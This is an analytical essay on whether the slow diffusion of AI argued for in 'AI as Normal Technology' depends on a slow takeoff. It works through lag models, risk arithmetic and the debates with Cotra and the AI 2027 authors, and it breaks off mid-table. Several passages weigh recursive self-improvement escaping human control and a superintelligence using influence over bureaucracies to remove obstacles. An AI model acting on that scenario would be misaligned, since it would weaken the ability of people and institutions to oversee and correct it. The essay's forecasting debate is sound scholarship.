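# Does slow AI diffusion depend on slow AI takeoff?

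## The slow-diffusion claim and what independence would mean

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it. They call AI "normal" to oppose the view that it is something like a separate species, which may soon become superintelligent and remake the world in a few years. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity as normal too. Their case for a slow pace rests largely on institutions. A new capability changes nothing in a bank or a hospital until someone turns it into a usable product, staff learn to work with it, and managers and regulators adjust, and each of these steps takes time. A reader may accept this account of institutions and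 still suspect that AI capabilities will far exceed human level within a few years. Whether the essay should still reassure that reader depends on whether slow spread requires slow growth in capability.

### Terms

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, including any changes to firms, laws and habits that this growth requires. In contract law, for example, a research team invents by training a language model that can follow legal prose, and a software company innovates by building a contract checker on top of the model. Diffusion occurs as law firms across a country use the checker for the first reading, train their junior lawyers differently, and agree with clients and insurers on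 who pays when it misses a clause.

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives an example, a measure and a set of obstacles for each.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests for models) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
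| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies (trials that give a tool to some people and not others) | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

A record benchmark score is therefore evidence of invention, but an economist can infer little from it alone about the other three rows.

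Deployment means making a capability available to users. It can be instant, as when a phone maker pushes a new assistant to every handset overnight. Diffusion takes longer, because people still have to find a use for the capability. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their first release. They also write that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. The word "deployed" matters here because institutions have time to prepare for a harm that requires diffusion, but may have only a day to prepare for one that requires just deployment.

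Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capabilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years, and a slow one takes decades. For example, a program might keep a company's books about as well as a trained accountant. If two years later its successor can find, in an afternoon, frauds that every audit firm in the world has missed, takeoff was fast. If reaching that level takes decades, takeoff was slow.

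Some writers define takeoff by AI's effects on the outside world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suggests measuring it by, for instance, how much faster batteries, materials and spacecraft improve. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect human-level AI soon but large changes in the world much later, and counts this as a belief in very slow takeoff. This measure is useful, partly because "superintelligence" is hard to define. But it makes slow diffusion a form of slow takeoff by definition, so we can only ask whether one depends on the other if takeoff refers to capability alone.

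Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the usual explanation of how a fast takeoff could happen. In RSI, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research better, and so on. Similarly, a machine shop can use its lathes to cut parts for more precise lathes, though the machinists still do the designing.

### Three versions of the claim

The independence claim is that friction keeps AI's impact gradual whatever the pace of capability gains. Friction is anything that slows diffusion, such as regulation, liability, retraining, reorganisation or distrust. Kapoor and Narayanan make nearly this claim when they write that their argument applies even if progress in AI methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". But the claim can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

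Independence could mean that friction is the same on any capability path. A safety regulator would then take as long to review a product from a superhuman system as one from a team of graduates, and a hospital board would be no quicker to trust it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, describes such a position, in which regulatory approval, liability, the management of organisational change and the need for infrastructure delay adoption "regardless of capability level". This fixed-friction version is the boldest of the three and the easiest to challenge, because a single large sector in which better AI clearly got through the same procedures sooner would count against it.

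In a more careful version of the claim, friction slows diffusion however fast AI improves, so long as AI cannot do the work of adaptation itself. That work includes connecting a new tool to a twenty-year-old database, rewriting procedures, teaching staff and assembling the evidence a regulator wants to see. While people have to do all of it, a sudden jump in what AI can do elsewhere does not speed it up. Opponents of the slow-diffusion claim dispute this condition. The same review describes their view that advanced systems might fit themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and remove their own deployment bottlenecks, in which case the history of earlier technologies would be a poor guide. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, similarly raises the possibility that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas employers had to restructure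 jobs around earlier technologies.

This human-adaptation version distinguishes the pace of capability growth from the level it reaches. Friction could be unaffected by pace and still stop holding back diffusion once capabilities reach a certain level. A slow takeoff would reach that level too, only later. In a fast takeoff, institutions would encounter systems at that level while still adapting to earlier ones.

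Finally, one could hold that friction lasts only if capability also grows slowly. This denies independence, but it is a natural position for anyone who believes in deployment feedback, the idea that AI must learn from real use, so that slow adoption also slows capability. The nearest thing to it in print is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement in Asterisk by Narayanan, Kapoor and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if "strong AGI" arrives and goes into use within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. In this version of the claim, slow takeoff and slow diffusion share a cause. A fast takeoff would then be evidence that the cause was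 weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed, which would bear on diffusion as well.

### Why a lag does not smooth anything by itself

Both "slow" and "gradual" appear in discussions of the essay, often as if they meant the same. A simple model pulls them apart. For each sector of the economy,

date of impact = date of capability + lag.

Suppose, as an illustration, that AI becomes able to do most work in every sector within a single year, and that every sector takes exactly 20 years to absorb it. Little would change for two decades, and then every sector would change within one year. The lag would delay the impact but leave it as abrupt as the rise in capability. The 20 years of warning would still be very valuable if people used them.

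If the lags instead range evenly from 5 to 35 years, the effects of the same one-year jump in capability spread over about 30 years, with roughly a thirtieth of the sectors changing each year. Gradual impact therefore requires either varied lags or a cap on how much can change per year. For example, a licensing office that can approve 50 products a year and receives 1,000 applications in one January will take 20 years to work through them. The cap creates varied lags because applicants later in the queue wait longer.

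Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the effects of powerful AI will arrive at different times in different parts of the economy. One reason is that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so the cycle of trying a product, finding its faults and improving it may have to run separately in each sector, and for complex tasks in each organisation. The other is that people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. A gap as wide as the one in the illustration has occurred before. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), electricity reached American farm households over 30 years after it reached the cities.

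The lags recorded so far for AI vary too, though over a narrower range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and physician training. If most lags fell between one year and ten, a one-year jump in capability would produce about a decade of disruption. That is more gradual than a sudden shock, but well short of the several decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take. Their evidence for longer lags comes from high-stakes prediction, such as judging which defendants will reoffend, where most systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical techniques.

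The model has a less obvious consequence. If capability arrives at different dates in different sectors, then

variance of impact dates = variance of capability dates + variance of lags + 2 × covariance of capability dates and lags.

The last term is negative if sectors that get capable AI later also absorb it faster. For example, if AI becomes capable in one sector in year 0 with a lag of 20 years, and in another in year 10 with a lag of 10 years, the impact reaches both in year 20. So a slow takeoff does not guarantee a gradual impact either, because the impact also depends on how the lag changes as AI improves.

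In Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the fitted trend in how long successful technologies took to reach 70% of American households falls from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Epoch AI attributes this at least partly to better infrastructure, such as computer networks and transport. When it included technologies that never reached 70%, it found no such trend in the time to reach 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that diffusion is speeding up at all, because counts of users leave out how many hours people use a technology and what it cost them to start. Buying a household gadget is also a much smaller step than reorganising a hospital. The trend still makes it risky to treat any historical lag as a constant, but it doesn't show whether AI capability in particular can shorten one.

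### How capability could shorten the lag

Suppose that a sector needs 20 years to absorb a new AI system, and that the tasks involved come one after another. Let 12 of those years consist of work that AI could do, such as building the product, cleaning up records and writing training material. Let the other 8 consist of things it cannot hurry: a trial that has to follow patients for years, an election before a law can pass, colleagues coming to trust a machine. If AI does its share ten times faster, the lag becomes

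8 + 12 ÷ 10 = 9.2 years.

These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for other figures. A hundredfold speed-up would bring the lag only to 8.12 years, and no speed-up could bring it below 8. The split between the two kinds of work matters far more than the size of the speed-up. A tenfold speed-up leaves a lag of 3.8 years if AI can do 18 of the 20 years of work, but 18.2 years if it can do only 2.

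Those who believe in friction can point to the 8 years that remain however capable AI becomes. Critics can reply that the lag has still more than halved, and that nobody has shown the 8 years to be fixed. Governments might change the law sooner, and better simulation might replace part of a trial. *Lab vs. Life* adds that nimble startups or lightly regulated countries may bypass the slow institutions by adopting early and outcompeting everyone else, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to limit the pace even then.

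Shortening the lags also brings them closer together, which may be the more serious effect for gradualness. In the earlier example, sectors had lags of 5 to 35 years. If 60% of every lag is work that AI can do ten times faster, the lags shrink to between 2.3 and 16.1 years, and the impact spreads over about 14 years instead of 30. If instead every sector has the same 5 years of irreducible human work, and sectors differ only in how much AI-doable work they have on top of that, the lags shrink to between 5 and 8 years. Every sector still has friction, and none is affected before year 5, but three decades of gradual change become about three years of upheaval. Defending gradual impact under a fast takeoff therefore requires showing that the amount of work AI cannot do differs a good deal between sectors, not just that such work exists.

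### What dependence does to a risk estimate

Slow takeoff and slow diffusion look like two separate safeguards against a sudden shock, but how much protection they give together depends on whether they tend to fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor have not put probabilities on their predictions, so the numbers here are again only illustrative. The example assumes that slow takeoff and slow diffusion each have a 70% chance, and that an abrupt impact requires both to fail.

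If takeoff speed and diffusion speed are independent, the chance of an abrupt impact is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If diffusion is fast exactly when takeoff is fast, the chance is 30%, and the prospect of slow diffusion does not reduce the risk beyond what slow takeoff already does. If slow diffusion has an even chance under a fast takeoff, the risk is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, which is two-thirds higher than under independence.

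The person who arrives at 15% still gives slow diffusion a 70% chance overall, which works out to about 79% if takeoff is slow and 50% if it is fast. Evidence about how institutions absorb today's AI applies mostly to the 79%. The risk of a shock depends on the 50%, for which there is no direct evidence, since nobody has yet seen a hospital or a ministry respond to AI that went from human level to far beyond it in a year or two. Under the fixed-friction version, that figure would be 70%, regardless of takeoff speed. Under the human-adaptation version, it depends on whether the new systems can do the adapting, and under the joint-slowness version, it would be low.

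Multiplying the two chances also assumes that an abrupt impact has to pass through adoption. Cotra questions this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan. Cotra accepts that automating every last job would take a long time, because the most conservative adopters hold it up. But Cotra is concerned about where the first explosive consequences appear, especially from harmful uses that regulation and customers' preferences do not restrain. In the lag model, that first danger depends on the shortest lag rather than the average lag, which describes the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker does not need to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Slow diffusion does not protect against a harm with almost no lag. Even if the two safeguards are independent, the chance that such a harm arrives abruptly is therefore the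 chance of a fast takeoff, which is 30% in this illustration.

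## What Narayanan and Kapoor have said about takeoff

In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote both that the speed of AI research does not affect their argument and that they reject a fast takeoff. They have returned to the subject several times since, partly because critics pressed them on it, and their later statements do not all support the same version of the claim that their argument doesn't depend on research speed.

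### The April 2025 essay

Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods is "arbitrarily sped up". They attribute the slowness of AI's impact to the cycle of trying a product, finding its faults and improving it, which faster invention does not by itself speed up. Since "arbitrarily" sets no limit, this sounds like the fixed-friction version of independence.

The word "methods" makes the claim more modest. Kapoor and Narayanan describe progress in methods as a ladder, on which each rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. With machine learning, for instance, programmers collect examples instead of working out the rules for each task. A system at the top of the ladder would do everything "out of the box", so nobody would have to develop applications. They doubt that the ladder leads there for high-stakes, real-world work.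 They point out that even social media companies still surround their recommendation models with about a million lines of ordinary code.

So Narayanan and Kapoor allow AI to advance at any speed, but assume that people will have application work to do at every stage. A fast takeoff, as its proponents imagine it, ends with systems that do this work themselves. One could accept the sentence about arbitrary speed-ups and still expect such systems to spread quickly, so that sentence fits the human-adaptation version better than the fixed-friction version.

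Kapoor and Narayanan reject fast takeoff when they explain how far ahead they are looking. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it, and they say they do not know what comes after. They suggest that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They see no need to look further because they "reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios", and they expect to see more clearly once the world they describe has arrived.

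This plan needs time, because governments would have little chance to reconsider if AI went from that world to far beyond human level in eighteen months. The advice to leave the further future for later therefore depends on slow takeoff, even if the prediction of slow diffusion does not. Kapoor and Narayanan also present their picture as the median outcome, which doesn't show how likely they think faster outcomes are.

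### The debate with Cotra

Slow takeoff matters more in the debate between Cotra and Narayanan, which Asterisk published the same month. Cotra described a future in which AI companies use their systems almost entirely to speed up research towards superintelligence, so the rest of the world notices little for a few years and then a great deal. Narayanan replied that "slow takeoff is core to my thinking", as is the gap between capability and adoption. In the same sentence, Narayanan predicted that the impact on everyone else would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

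Cotra's scenario is a fast takeoff, the case that matters here, so this is an unconditional claim that slow diffusion does not depend on slow takeoff. But someone who relied only on the adoption gap would not need to call slow takeoff core. Narayanan also later granted that one kind of evidence from inside AI companies would substantially change these views.

Cotra then asked why progress should be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. Narayanan expects continuity by default and thinks researchers can partly create it by measuring the right things. He added that abandoning this assumption would be very bad for policy, because people could demand burdensome precautions against anything that might arrive without warning, just as they could against aliens landing tomorrow. This is a reason to be careful about policies that assume a sudden jump, but it doesn't make a jump less likely.

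Cotra asked Narayanan about a general-purpose personal assistant, arriving in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it. Narayanan listed the barriers: unreliability, cost, a poor grasp of context, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. If all such barriers fell within a year or two, even for one application, Narayanan would significantly revise the forecast that AI will affect the world gradually.

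If the only delays came from frictions that stay the same as AI improves, there would be little reason to revise the expected delay, since a better assistant does not make a hospital board or a court decide faster. Narayanan's answer makes sense if part of the expected delay comes from AI's shortcomings. He thinks these will probably take a long time to fix, but said that this is "not logically required".

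### Is recursive self-improvement the real disagreement?

The essay discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI) only briefly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that RSI may be possible and could bring unbounded speed-ups in methods, but they think AI will more likely take on a gradually rising share of AI research than achieve RSI at a single moment. They also doubt that more research brings proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

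Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, quotes this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario. The group expects an RSI loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that most of the claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. Alexander calls this the key point of disagreement, but says the essay treats it as "something of a sideshow". He also accepts that automation will increase gradually but denies that this is reassuring, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

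The arithmetic supports Alexander here. Suppose that AI's capability, on some scale, doubles in a year, and that each later doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before, because better systems do the research faster. The first ten doublings then take about four and a half years and multiply capability roughly a thousandfold. Without some outside limit, all further doublings would fit into the next six months or so, since

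1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

In this story, recursive self-improvement (RSI) develops gradually, with no single day on which it is achieved. Ruling out a fast takeoff requires showing that some limit would prevent it, and a gradual start is not evidence of such a limit.

In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander mostly talks past them in his reply. They said recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a crux for him but not for them. They do not expect it to lead to superintelligence, because they think better technical design cannot overcome "the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI systems". For the same reason, they wrote that a disappointing model should not make readers more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of it. In a footnote, however, they wrote that their whole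 thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved".

A crux is a claim that would change someone's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The footnote leaves open whether RSI is one. Suppose the thesis has a 10% chance of being wrong without RSI. RSI would be a minor consideration if it raised that chance to 15%, but almost anyone would call it a crux if it raised the chance to 60%. The footnote is consistent with either figure. The footnote does conflict with the advice to ignore breakthroughs, at least if the breakthrough is RSI, but it does not necessarily conflict with independence, because the thesis covers safety as well as economics. Narayanan and Kapoor regard their arguments on the two subjects as largely separate, so they might think that RSI threatens human control of AI more than it threatens slow diffusion.

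The phrase "building and deploying" also combines two claims. Bottlenecks to building powerful systems would keep takeoff slow, since even an AI that redesigned itself would have to wait for something outside the laboratory. Bottlenecks to deploying them could keep diffusion slow even after a fast takeoff. Only the claim about deploying supports the view that slow diffusion doesn't depend on slow takeoff. If recursive self-improvement is harmless because of the bottlenecks to building, Narayanan and Kapoor are relying on slow takeoff.

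Alexander argues that AI companies can adopt their own systems with little friction, and that once they have superintelligence they could use it to reduce bottlenecks elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI will not be that influential, since they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But this is a prediction about how capable AI will become. If it were wrong, slow institutions would offer less protection, so the argument about institutions depends partly on a limit to takeoff.

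Alexander is therefore right that the essay says too little about RSI, but the two sides disagree more about whether the systems RSI produces could do much about obstacles outside the laboratory. Someone could expect RSI next year and still side with Narayanan and Kapoor if they thought those systems could not. The guide asserts this limit more than it argues for it.

### The concession about strong AGI

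Two months after the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor signed the joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI "developed and deployed" in the next decade would not be one. One reason they give is that such systems would, by definition, be better than people at moving to new tasks as machines take over the old ones. This undercuts one of the essay's arguments for gradual impact, that people will keep moving to work that AI cannot yet do. They can do that only while they learn the new work faster than AI does.

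How much Narayanan and Kapoor conceded depends on what "deployed" means. If it means that strong AGI is already at work throughout the economy, they conceded almost nothing, because the condition assumes rapid diffusion. But in the guide they had insisted that deployment is different from diffusion and can be near-instant. If they meant that here, they accepted that making strong AGI available would be enough to end normality, however slowly hospitals and ministries responded. That would directly contradict the fixed-friction version. The wording may not support such an exact reading, since Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote the first draft and the others edited it until it represented their views.

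Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation expresses the joint-slowness version. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think that building it will require deployment feedback. If it arrived within a decade, this feedback would have worked much faster than they thought possible. If it arrived more gradually, they say, their framework could remain helpful along the way. Building the same AI system might therefore refute their view in 2033 but not in 2075.

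The statement also contains forecasts about takeoff rather than diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI will probably become reliable at simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website, within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this will likely take much longer. At the time, the three *AI 2027* signatories had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what AI will be able to do rather than who will adopt it.

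Both sides also agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and "potentially catastrophic". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only diffusion matters. If harm could come only from AI spreading slowly through institutions, outsiders would have years to discover what a company had built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly notes that some people find a fast takeoff with slow diffusion especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to release its AI.

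### RSI "achievable in the lab"

The 2025 guide said the AI community was nowhere close to RSI, but by 2026 Narayanan was treating it as a nearer prospect. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan called RSI "achievable in the lab" and asked the audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year.

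In the talk, Narayanan used "RSI" for a wide range of possibilities. At the modest end, a language model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan likened this to a glorified version of the automatic tuning that researchers have long used. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expected near-term RSI to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency. Still, if RSI becomes more achievable, the case for gradual impact will have to depend more on what happens outside the laboratory.

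Narayanan said in a talk that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as RSI. He defined the discontinuity as one that makes AI's future impacts look very different from past ones. That makes the exception close to a truism, since any framework drawn from past impacts fails once impacts stop resembling the past. He also made a claim that is easier to test, that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a strong claim that employment is independent of laboratory milestones, but it does not cover the sudden harms that worry Cotra, most of which could happen while nearly everyone still had a job.

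Narayanan separates RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies any other. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly divides the beliefs of people who expect rapid change into imminent RSI, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. The division is useful because slow takeoff means that RSI does not quickly lead to superintelligence, whereas slow diffusion means that superintelligence does not quickly lead to transformation.

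Narayanan's main example blurs these two links. People expect superintelligence to cure cancer, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, so he concludes that the bottlenecks to superintelligence are external. If a system designed an effective drug for every cancer in one afternoon and then had to wait 12 years for the trials, takeoff would have been fast by the usual definition, and only the benefit would be late. In Narayanan's usage, the system would not yet count as superintelligent, because he and Kapoor care about power, the ability to change one's environment. Their denial that RSI leads to superintelligence is therefore partly a claim about diffusion, and they could accept a faster takeoff in capability than the denial suggests.

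Narayanan also argued that today's models are already capable enough to transform the economy, but that organisations first have to integrate them with their systems, supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and change rules that forbid useful applications. On this view, the transformation would still happen, over a couple of decades, even if models never improved again.

That may well be true, but better models could still shorten the delay by doing some of the integration. Narayanan also counts unreliability, a property of the models themselves, as a barrier. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that a barrier can persist despite rapid gains in capability. But AI companies can work on reliability directly, and Narayanan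 hopes it will keep improving.

Narayanan came closest to stating the condition in the human-adaptation version in a September 2026 note. He argues that even if AI automated every task that someone could specify, people would still do the hard-to-formalise work in between and so remain a bottleneck. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. But "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement in a closed loop without people) could disrupt this, and he considers it a better target for regulation than limits on computing power. If governments have to prevent the closed loop, slow takeoff depends partly on policy, and the forecast of gradual change depends on whether that policy succeeds.

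*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a research organisation to study the bottlenecks to AI's impact, is the latest version of the argument and is more cautious than the essay. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation "more than progress in capabilities". This wording leaves room for capability to affect the pace, which "arbitrarily sped up" did not. They also list the prospects of RSI among the things the world needs evidence about.

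### Do they need only slow diffusion?

The most charitable way to reconcile these statements is that Narayanan and Kapoor believe separately in slow takeoff and slow diffusion, but their conclusion depends only on slow diffusion. Critics could then refute their rejection of fast takeoff without affecting that conclusion. This position is coherent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise treats takeoff and diffusion as "related but distinct", and describes rapid progress inside laboratories without immediate economic effects as one possibility.

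Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor have said fits the reading that slow diffusion doesn't depend on slow takeoff, and that slow takeoff is a further opinion they hold. Examples include the essay's remark about arbitrary speed-ups, Narayanan's prediction that impact will be gradual whatever AI companies do, the guide's advice not to react to breakthroughs, and the keynote's claim about laboratory milestones. The 50-year forecast about jobs also fits, as an example of the further opinion. Even Narayanan's statement that "Slow takeoff is core to my thinking" is compatible with this reading, if he meant core to a wider outlook that includes safety.

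Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade. This does not fit the idea that slow diffusion is sufficient by itself. If it were, the arrival of strong AGI would be a surprise about technology, but they could still expect its effects to take decades. The footnote about RSI and the keynote's exception for a discontinuity also suggest that slow diffusion is not sufficient, though less clearly, since each might concern safety or some unusual event.

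The reconciliation also rests on a confusion between needing a belief and having grounds for it. Narayanan and Kapoor may need only slow diffusion, but deployment feedback is part of their case for both slow diffusion and slow takeoff, so a fast takeoff would weaken their case for slow diffusion too. They would still have the arguments from law, liability and reorganisation, which do not depend on how AI learns.

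Narayanan and Kapoor's statements fit together better if their claim about friction covers a limited range of AI progress. On this reading, they hold that friction sets the pace of change, however fast methods improve, up to the advanced but controllable AI that the essay describes, and they make no prediction beyond that point. This is consistent with their concession about strong AGI, their exception for a discontinuity and their refusal to look further ahead. It conflicts only with their most sweeping remarks, especially the promise that impact will be gradual no matter what happens inside AI companies.

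On this reading, takeoff speed determines how long the independence claim applies. If institutions need 30 years to absorb AI, and AI reaches the horizon 30 years from now, the framework covers the whole process. If AI reaches the horizon in three years, the framework covers only those three years, and the other 27 years of diffusion happen in a world that Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot meaningfully reason about.

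## Hospitals and offices: how far friction depends on capability

The strongest evidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay comes from decisions that can badly hurt someone. In earlier research, they and their colleagues listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and then act on the prediction. For example, a court may predict who will reoffend, and a child-protection agency may predict which children are at risk. Kapoor and Narayanan report that in most of these cases the organisation still uses regression, which calculates a weighted sum of a few hand-picked facts about a person. Few organisations use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and none seem to use transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots.

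Kapoor and Narayanan think safety explains much of this delay, because nobody can test a complicated model under every condition in which it will be used. Their main example is a tool from Epic, a hospital software supplier, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such a prescription is an excellent clue in old records, because someone has already made the diagnosis, but it doesn't help on a ward, where the tool has to identify sepsis before the doctor does.

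This failure gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it isn't an example of slow adoption, because they had already installed the tool when it overwhelmed doctors with alarms. The tool also failed because it lacked the capability to predict well, so we can't infer from it how long hospitals would take to adopt one that caught nearly every case.

The list of 50 uses is similarly ambiguous. An agency may keep using regression because it can't validate anything newer, or because newer methods are barely better at predicting people's futures. Kapoor and Narayanan should take the second explanation seriously, since they argue that chance limits how well anyone can forecast events such as elections. If that explanation is right, the agency is missing little and there is no real lag. A method that clearly works but still hasn't been adopted would be better evidence of friction. The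 diagnostic systems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come closer to this, since they often succeed in research settings years before they reach patients.

### Why electric factories took forty years

The essay's historical evidence is about reorganisation rather than safety. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station.

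Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, summarises David's explanation. Factory owners at first just replaced the old power source with electricity and kept the heavy overhead shafts that carried power to the machines, which brought almost no gain. The gain came when engineers gave every machine its own small motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan add that workers in these factories had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Industries had to learn all this by experiment.

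Steam was also slow because the sectors that used it were at first a small part of the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that this delayed its gains until after 1830, according to the IMF (2025). Generative AI has started in much more of the economy. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80% of American occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. AI may well repeat the delay from reorganisation, but probably not the delay from starting in a few industries.

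The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but would give two other episodes equal weight. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. So the forty years that electrification took are one case among several rather than a standard delay.

### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

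Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, argues that the 50 uses are a relic of the 2010s. At that time, a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A chatbot requires none of this, because a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask what is missing. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He says this adoption has "mostly bypassed institutions". He thinks it was possible because AI is general enough, and in some ways enough like a person, for lawyers to consult it as they would a paralegal.

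Alexander also argues that the boldest adopters, rather than the most careful, set the pace. He points out that X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions once it was back online.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their AI as Normal Technology guide that deployment is not diffusion. Knowing how many people can use a tool, or have tried it, reveals little about how long they use it and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They consider even this use sensible, because an unreliable assistant can still catch errors. They say doctors know the difference between getting a second opinion and handing over the decision,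 and that malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation help maintain that distinction.

The figures of 76% and 12% come from about the same time, so the two surveys probably asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctor. Even if 76% is right, those doctors avoided only the friction of procurement, integration and formal training. They were still liable, because a doctor who accepts bad advice from a chatbot is responsible for the patient. Alexander has shown that AI can spread quickly where a professional still signs off on the result, but this is weaker evidence about how soon hospitals would let AI act without that approval.

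However, the signature may offer less protection than it seems to. Licensing rules restrict who may approve a treatment but not who may propose it. If AI became much better than doctors, a doctor might approve nearly everything it proposed. The hospital would then have handed most of its medical judgement to AI without any change in the law. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that doctors keep the two uses apart comes from 2023 and 2024, when doctors had good reason to distrust the chatbot.

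The boldest adopters matter most for some effects of AI but not for others. National productivity depends on what most firms do, at least until bold new firms displace the slow ones, as the title of Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) suggests. But a single official with a chatbot could affect a whole country. Alexander mentions press reports, denied by the government, that AI may have determined American tariff rates in 2025. If the reports were true, one short session would have had a larger effect than thousands of hours of transcription.

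### Use at work in 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the best figures were from August 2024. About 40% of American adults used generative AI then, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* summarises newer data from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

| American workers aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
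|---|---|---|
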